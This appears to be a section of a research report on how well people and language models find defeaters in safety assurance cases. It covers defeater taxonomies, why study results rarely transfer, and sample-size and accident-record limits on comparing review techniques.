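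Blodgett and colleagues improved agreement between annotators partly by avoiding fallacies that require outside knowledge to identify. For example, they narrowed the definition of the straw man fallacy because annotators would otherwise have to know what the opponent thinks. In a safety case, the same policy would exclude many important defeaters, including the doubt about a drone's battery monitor drifting out of calibration.

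GPT-4o and o1, both from 2024, did much worse than the annotators on the same three texts. The annotators' agreed version contained 14 fallacies, of which o1 labelled three correctly and GPT-4o one. Both models still had an overall F1 of about 0.9, because labelling every clause as sound would be right more than 90% of the time. When the researchers excluded clauses that both the model and the agreed version treated as sound, F1 was 0.08 for o1 and 0.05 for GPT-4o, compared with 0.59 to 0.73 for the annotators. Including definitions and tests in the prompt improved the models' performance, but including examples of fallacies didn't.

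The models in this experiment had to find the fallacies as well as name them. Finding an unmarked flaw in a long argument is much harder than a pure labelling test, such as the classroom quizzes on fallacies, where someone has already picked out the flawed passage and the model only has to name the fallacy.

*Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much such hints help in machine learning research. It paired 1,858 experiment designs from published papers with copies that contained a planted flaw. The median change affected only 2% of the text. Models had to choose the sounder design in each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. Claude Opus 5 chose correctly both times for 77.9% of the pairs, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

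A reader who compares two versions can see exactly where to look, but someone reviewing a real safety case has no sound copy to compare it with. When Ebadian and colleagues had models rate each design separately, accuracy was 4 to 19 percentage points lower than in a single comparison. Opus 5 did best, but it rated the sound design higher in only 68.8% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

On 896 of the harder pairs, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better when the prompt stated that one design was flawed, and better still when it also named the kind of flaw. A labelling test always reveals that one design is flawed.

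In many of the wrong answers, the model identified the planted change but classified it as standard practice or as justified by the reasons given in the design. Finding a flaw therefore requires judging whether a detail matters, as well as reading closely. People with graduate training in machine learning had similar difficulty when they checked a sample of the pairs. In most of the pairs they rejected or found ambiguous, they agreed that the method had changed but not that the change clearly made the experiment worse. From the checkers' verdicts, Ebadian and colleagues estimate that 86% of the pairs contain a valid flaw. A researcher who plants flaws in a safety case would need several experts to confirm each one before scoring reviewers against it.

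## Which kinds of defeater each technique finds, and why results rarely transfer

A technique with a recall of 50% might find half of every kind of defeater, or it might find all the ambiguous terms in a safety case and none of the missing hazards. A team needs to know which kinds the technique misses so that it can look for them another way. Most studies report only overall scores, so the best clues are the example defeaters that researchers published with the scores.

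### Five kinds of defeater

The most useful existing classification is in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*. Two researchers independently coded the defeaters in six safety arguments, some written by their own team, and settled on seven categories with 38 sub-types. Too few examples have been published to fill that many groups, so the table uses five broader kinds. The table's examples come from the taxonomy and all concern small drones.

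| Kind | How to recognise it | Closest categories in the taxonomy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw of inference | The claim doesn't follow even if the premises are true | Most of the logical fallacies | The drone receives a signal on the ground, so it will receive one in the air |
| Unclear language | Readers could take the wording in different ways | Fallacious use of language; ambiguous requirements | "Fresh off the charger" doesn't specify how long the battery has been charging |
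| Weak or missing evidence | The evidence is absent, unreliable or unlike real use | Evidence validity; omission of key evidence | The tests that set the wind limit did not include turbulent wind |
| Unstated assumption | The argument depends on something it never states, which could be false even if everything works as designed | Missing or incorrect requirements | Nobody designed the diagnostics to check the communications system |
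| Failure condition | Something goes wrong in the equipment, its operation or its surroundings | Contextual, structural and adversarial defeaters | The battery comes loose |

The taxonomy's examples for its seventh category, uncertainty, are failure conditions too.

These kinds overlap, and so do the taxonomy's categories, as its compilers acknowledge. Gusty wind, for example, appears in four categories. It is omitted evidence if the case cites only the current wind speed, a contextual defeater if the wind drains the battery, an evidence problem if the tests left out turbulence, and an uncertainty if the turbulence is random. The taxonomy also seems to mislabel one example, the argument that a drone is safe because its last 100 flights succeeded. It calls this a gambler's fallacy, but the argument is an ordinary generalization, and perhaps a hasty one.

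The same team's later work shows how much the label depends on the person applying it. *Defeater Cards* labels the drone's sensor disagreement in glare an evidence problem and the DNA circuit's timing drift a logical one, but both are failure conditions under the tests in the table.

Khakzad Shahandashti's thesis divides weaknesses in assurance cases into aleatory uncertainty (randomness), epistemic uncertainty (gaps in knowledge), ontological uncertainty (things nobody has thought of) and argumentation uncertainty, and uses "defeaters" only for the last group. Random turbulence would therefore count as a defeater in the drone taxonomy but not in this one. Yet the recorded defeaters the thesis uses to test GPT-4 Turbo all describe equipment or its operation going wrong. If two studies report different numbers of failure conditions, the difference may come from how they classified their findings.

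### What the published results cover

The next table shows what evidence exists for each technique on each of the five kinds of defeater, for safety cases only. "Measured" means that there are published counts of how many defeaters of that kind the technique produced. "Examples" means at least one published example but no count, and "unknown" means neither.

| Technique | Inference | Language | Evidence | Assumptions | Failure conditions |
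|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided reading | Measured: 30 of 45 findings | Measured: 10 of 45 | Measured: 5 of 45 | Examples | Unknown |
| Fallacy taxonomy | Examples | Examples | Examples | Unknown | Unknown |
| Checklist or review criteria | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Structured outside review | Examples | Examples | Measured: 8 of 20 defeaters | Examples | Examples |
| Language model given one claim | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Examples (a miss) | Examples |
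| Language model given a fragment | Unknown | Unknown | Examples | Unknown | Examples |
| Language model given a whole case | Unknown | Unknown | Examples | Unknown | Unknown |

The counts for unaided reading come from regrouping the findings of Greenwell and colleagues' two readers, and those for structured review come from regrouping the defeaters from the outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case. The entries for the fallacy taxonomy are weak evidence because its authors demonstrated it on flaws they already knew about.

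Eighteen of the 35 cells are unknown and only four are measured. None of those four gives recall, because nobody knows how many flaws of each kind the cases contained. Two-thirds of the readers' findings in 2006 were flaws of inference, but the readers may have been good at spotting them or the cases may have contained many of them. Measuring recall by kind would require a case with a known number of flaws of each kind.

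In the psychology papers with planted errors, all seven errors that every AI system missed were omissions. This gives some reason to worry that a language model reviewing a safety case would overlook missing evidence, although seven errors from ten papers is a small sample to generalize from.

### Does the pattern come from the technique or the instructions?

The researchers gave people and language models different tasks, which may be why the table seems to show that people find faulty reasoning while language models identify equipment failures. Greenwell and colleagues' readers were examining the form of the arguments, so they had little reason to list ways an altimeter could fail.

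Gohar, Lutz and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 only what could defeat a single claim about the system, so the obvious answers were ways the system could go wrong. A person given the same instruction might well produce similar answers.

The York University team showed GPT-4 Turbo some of the argument, but the example in the prompt was a failure condition, a light bulb that might be defective, and this may have led the model to suggest more failure conditions. The reference defeaters were also failure conditions, so a model that criticised the reasoning instead would have scored badly.

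Eliminative argumentation's definition of a rebutting defeater leads people to list hazards, whether or not they use a language model. Goodenough (2015), in *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, gives the presence of a hazard as an example of a rebutting defeater because it contradicts the claim that the system is safe.

A required format can also favour some kinds of defeater. In AI-supported eliminative argumentation, the model has to identify where in the argument each problem lies. Rohlinger and colleagues' scoring program gives this part a 0 if the defeater describes a place in words without referring to a labelled element. This suits a faulty claim, which has a label, better than a missing hazard. No element of the case deals with a missing hazard, so the writer has to attach the doubt to some broader claim.

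The structured review may likewise have found missing warrants more because its notation calls for warrants than because of the rest of its procedure.

The drone taxonomy paper offers its taxonomy as a checklist, but warns that keeping to it may limit reviewers' creativity. It also notes that organisations search with different aims, from a broad look for risks to adversarial testing. Two organisations could therefore use the same checklist and find quite different defeaters.

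A fairly small experiment could start to separate the two influences. Researchers would give the same complete case to people and language models, telling some of each to judge only whether each step follows and others to list anything that could make the system unsafe. If both people and models reported mainly flaws of form under the first instruction and mainly failure conditions under the second, the instructions would explain most of the pattern. If models kept listing failure conditions when told to judge the form, the models themselves would explain it.

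In *LLMs as Judges*, one of the doubts that a model generated about a whole case concerned the test logs cited as evidence. A model can therefore produce doubts about evidence when the case includes some, but a single example can't show how often this happens.

### What changes between studies

Three evaluations of language models used CERN's Machine Protection System case, the nearest thing the field has to a shared test. Their results still can't be ranked, because they used different models and measures. Gohar, Lutz and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and measured recall; the York team tested GPT-4 Turbo and relied mainly on similarity of wording; and Viger and colleagues tested GPT-4 and had reviewers score how specific each part of its defeaters was.

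Studies of the other techniques differ at least as much. They vary in at least seven features, any of which could reverse a ranking of two techniques. The numbers in this part are invented, except where a study is named.

#### Reviewers' expertise

According to Viger, experienced system engineers often generate the defeaters, but many of the inspection experiments used students. This difference could change which technique looks better. For example, a fallacy list might raise the share of flaws that students find from 20% to 35%, because it teaches them errors they had never heard of. The same list might lower the share from 50% to 45% for assessors who already know those errors, because consulting it takes time away from reading. A trial with students would then favor a list that makes experienced assessors less effective. Experience may have had a similar effect on the results for perspective-based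 reading at Maryland, where only readers with low or medium experience improved significantly.

#### The safety case

Suppose reviewers with a fallacy list find 60% of the flaws of inference in a case and 20% of the failure conditions, and a language model finds 20% of the flaws and 60% of the conditions. In a case with 15 flaws of inference and five failure conditions, the reviewers find ten of the 20 defeaters and the model finds six. If the case has five flaws of inference and 15 failure conditions, the results reverse even though neither technique has changed. Real documents can have a similar effect, since the readers at Strathclyde benefited from scenarios on one specification but not the other.

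#### The reference set

The same reversal can happen within a single case. A reviewer who finds faulty inferences gets no credit for them if engineers compiled the reference set by asking how each component could fail, and a model that finds overlooked equipment failures gets none if logicians compiled it. *Defeater Cards* calls for recording the source of every defeater, partly because sources differ in their biases and gaps. Researchers could publish this information with their reference sets so that others can see which techniques each set is likely to favour.

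#### The counting rule

Changing the counting rule reverses a published result. In the 2006 separation case, reader B reported more findings than reader A, but A comes out well ahead if the case's repeated inference is counted only once.

Counting partial matches can also change which technique leads. Suppose technique X completely matches 40 of 100 reference defeaters and partly matches ten more, while technique Y completely matches 30 and partly matches 45. X leads by 40 to 30 if only complete matches count, but Y leads by 75 to 50 if partial matches count too. Graydon and Lehman note that some researchers criticised a model for not producing the "right number" of defeaters, and ask what that number is supposed to be.

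#### Access to system documents

*LLMs as Judges* cites an air traffic control safety case that can exceed 500 pages and refers to nearly 400 supporting documents. Reviewers told to check every figure against its source could find many defeaters if they had those documents. If they didn't, they would spend their time listing files they can't open, and a quick check of the argument's form would work better.

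Lack of documents can also change which doubts count as valid. Authors often assume that reviewers know the system as well as they do, so an outsider may report a gap that any developer could close with one reference. Judges are more likely to accept that doubt if they expect the case to stand alone.

#### Time allowed

Some techniques find most of their defeaters early, so the result of a comparison can depend on how long reviewers work. Suppose unaided reviewers find six defeaters in the first hour and one in each later hour. Reviewers using a structured procedure find none in the first hour, because they are learning the notation, and then four an hour. After two hours, the unaided reviewers have found seven defeaters and the structured reviewers four. After four hours, the unaided reviewers have found nine and the structured reviewers 12.

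Actual studies differ by much more than that. The software inspectors had two hours for each document, while the team that reviewed Google DeepMind's case spent about four person-months. According to the drone taxonomy, some organisations also do only one round of defeater analysis, while others return to the risky areas several times.

#### Model and prompt

Even with one model, which approach looks best can depend on the prompt and the measure. Of the York team's four prompts, the plainest scored highest on fuzzy matching and lowest with the human assessors.

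Rankings of people against models also go out of date. If reviewers had beaten GPT-3.5 in a fair trial, we still would not know whether they would beat a model from 2026.

Several of these features usually change at once, so a reader can rarely tell which one caused a difference in results. A trial that tested two techniques on the same case, with similarly skilled reviewers, the same time limit and the same judges, would remove most of the doubt about that comparison. It would still need repeating on other cases before anyone could rely on its ranking of the two techniques elsewhere.

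### How many reviewers a comparison needs

A fair trial can also fail because it is too small. Suppose unaided reviewers find 40% of the flaws planted in a safety case, and researchers want to know whether a checklist raises this to 55%. They want an 80% chance of detecting a rise of that size (the trial's power) and accept a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none.

If every chance to find a flaw were independent of the others, the usual formula for comparing two proportions would give the number needed in each group:

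n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.40, p₂ is 0.55 and p̄ is their average, 0.475. The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution: 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk in a two-sided test, and 0.84 to the 80% power. The result is about 173 observations per group.

If nine reviewers each examined a case with 20 flaws, they would supply 180 observations, each recording whether one reviewer found one flaw. These observations aren't independent, because a skilled reviewer tends to find many of the flaws and a tired one tends to miss many. Twenty results from one person therefore contain less information than 20 results from 20 people.

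Statisticians describe this with a within-reviewer correlation, ρ, and multiply the number of observations by a design effect of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of flaws per reviewer. If ρ is 0.1, the calculation runs as follows:

- Design effect: 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9.
- Observations needed per group: 173 × 2.9 ≈ 502.
- Reviewers needed per group: 502 / 20 ≈ 25.1, which rounds up to 26.

Even a correlation of 0.1 allows for large differences between reviewers. If reviewers find eight of the 20 flaws on average, the standard deviation would be about 3.7 flaws, so roughly two-thirds of them would find between four and 12. The number of reviewers needed depends heavily on this correlation, which nobody has published for safety case reviewers.

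| Within-reviewer correlation | Reviewers per group, 20 flaws | Reviewers per group, 100 flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 26 | 19 |
| 0.2 | 42 | 36 |
| 0.3 | 58 | 54 |

Planting more flaws helps much less than recruiting more reviewers, unless the correlation is close to zero. With a correlation of 0.1, a study would need at least 18 reviewers per group, however many flaws it planted. A safety case with 100 planted flaws would also be unrealistic.

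The calculation assumes two equal groups, with each reviewer in only one of them, and the same correlation in both. It treats all flaws as equally hard to find and leaves out false alarms. It also covers only one safety case, so even a clear result might not hold for a case with different flaws. An improvement of 15 percentage points is large. Detecting a rise from 40% to 45% under the same assumptions would take about 223 reviewers per group.

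Most of the studies of safety cases were far too small for such a comparison, though few attempted one. Greenwell and colleagues had two readers, and the user study that Viger describes had eight practitioners. If the researchers had split those eight into two groups of four, with 20 flaws each and a correlation of 0.1, they would have had at most about a 20% chance of detecting the rise from 40% to 55%.

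The inspection experiments came closer to the required sample size. The first Maryland experiment had 48 students, just short of the 52 needed for two groups of 26, but they worked in 16 teams. It still found a significant benefit from scenarios, which raised the average detection rate by about 14 percentage points over ad hoc reading. Each team inspected two documents with more known faults than in this example, and combining three readers' findings probably evened out some of the differences in skill. The result may also have been luck. Small studies that reach significance tend to overestimate an effect, which would fit the weaker results in the European replications.

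Filling in the table of techniques and kinds would take even more reviewers. If the 20 flaws were divided equally among the five kinds, each reviewer would have only four flaws of inference to find. The design effect would fall to 1.3, but researchers would need 57 reviewers per group to detect the same rise for that kind alone.

Running a language model many times shows how consistent it is, but estimating its recall more precisely requires more flaws and more cases. Twenty-six runs would share the same strengths and blind spots, so they would resemble one reviewer reading the case 26 times. The York reference set has 20 defeaters, so a recall of 40% has a margin of error of about 21 points either way, even if the defeaters are independent. That margin is too wide to reliably distinguish 40% from 55%.

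Finding 52 qualified people is difficult but may be possible. In *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, Graydon and Holloway suggest that companies let employees donate time as research subjects, much as professionals donate time to review technical papers. They add that volunteers' limited time also restricts how much material they can be given. An experiment might therefore recruit enough reviewers and still have to use a case much smaller than the ones engineers review at work.

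### Why accident records can't settle the question

Finding defeaters is meant to prevent harm, so the most convincing evidence for a technique would be fewer accidents among the systems whose developers used it. In a paper that grew out of a 2014 workshop, Graydon and Holloway examine how to test whether software safety standards work, and explain why such evidence is so hard to get. Testing a review technique is hard for the same reasons, and the effect to detect is usually smaller than that of a whole standard.

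Accidents are too rare to be a practical measure of a technique's effect. Graydon and Holloway point out that developers of transport aircraft aim to make certain accidents unlikely to happen even once across the working lives of all aircraft of a type. Suppose a technique halves an accident rate of one per million operating hours. With the same power and error risk as before, researchers would need about 47 million hours of operation in each group, and around 70 accidents would happen during the study. If the initial rate were one per billion hours, they would need about 47 billion hours in each group.

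A lower accident rate would not show that the technique was responsible either, because careful developers may be more likely to search thoroughly for defeaters, and their systems might have been safer anyway. If developers instead searched hardest when a system was especially dangerous, an effective technique could appear to be associated with more accidents.

Less serious faults are more common than accidents, so researchers could count those instead. But companies may refuse to release their records for fear of helping competitors or exposing themselves to legal claims. Records from different companies may also not be comparable. Graydon and Holloway give the example of one organisation that logs every defect it finds and another that starts logging only after unit testing. The second would appear to have fewer defects even if its software was no better. They suggest that a trusted intermediary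 could collect, anonymise and combine companies' data, which would help address confidentiality concerns but wouldn't make the records consistent.

Another approach is to test the parts of a standard separately. Researchers can measure a single technique by experiment, for instance by counting how many planted defects people find in a piece of code. Experiments can establish cause and effect much better than historical records can. But the value of a technique may depend on what else a team does. For example, a search for failure conditions adds little if a good safety analysis has already found them, but might add a great deal if the analysis was poor.

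Researchers can also test conditions that a technique must meet to work. One proposal from the workshop was to investigate whether assessors have the skills and education to judge the safety arguments that some standards require. Such a test can reveal a problem, but passing it doesn't prove that the whole approach works, because another condition may still fail. Similarly, with planted flaws, a report of no defeaters deserves little trust if the reviewers missed most of the flaws, but reviewers who find nearly all of them may still miss the flaw that causes an accident.
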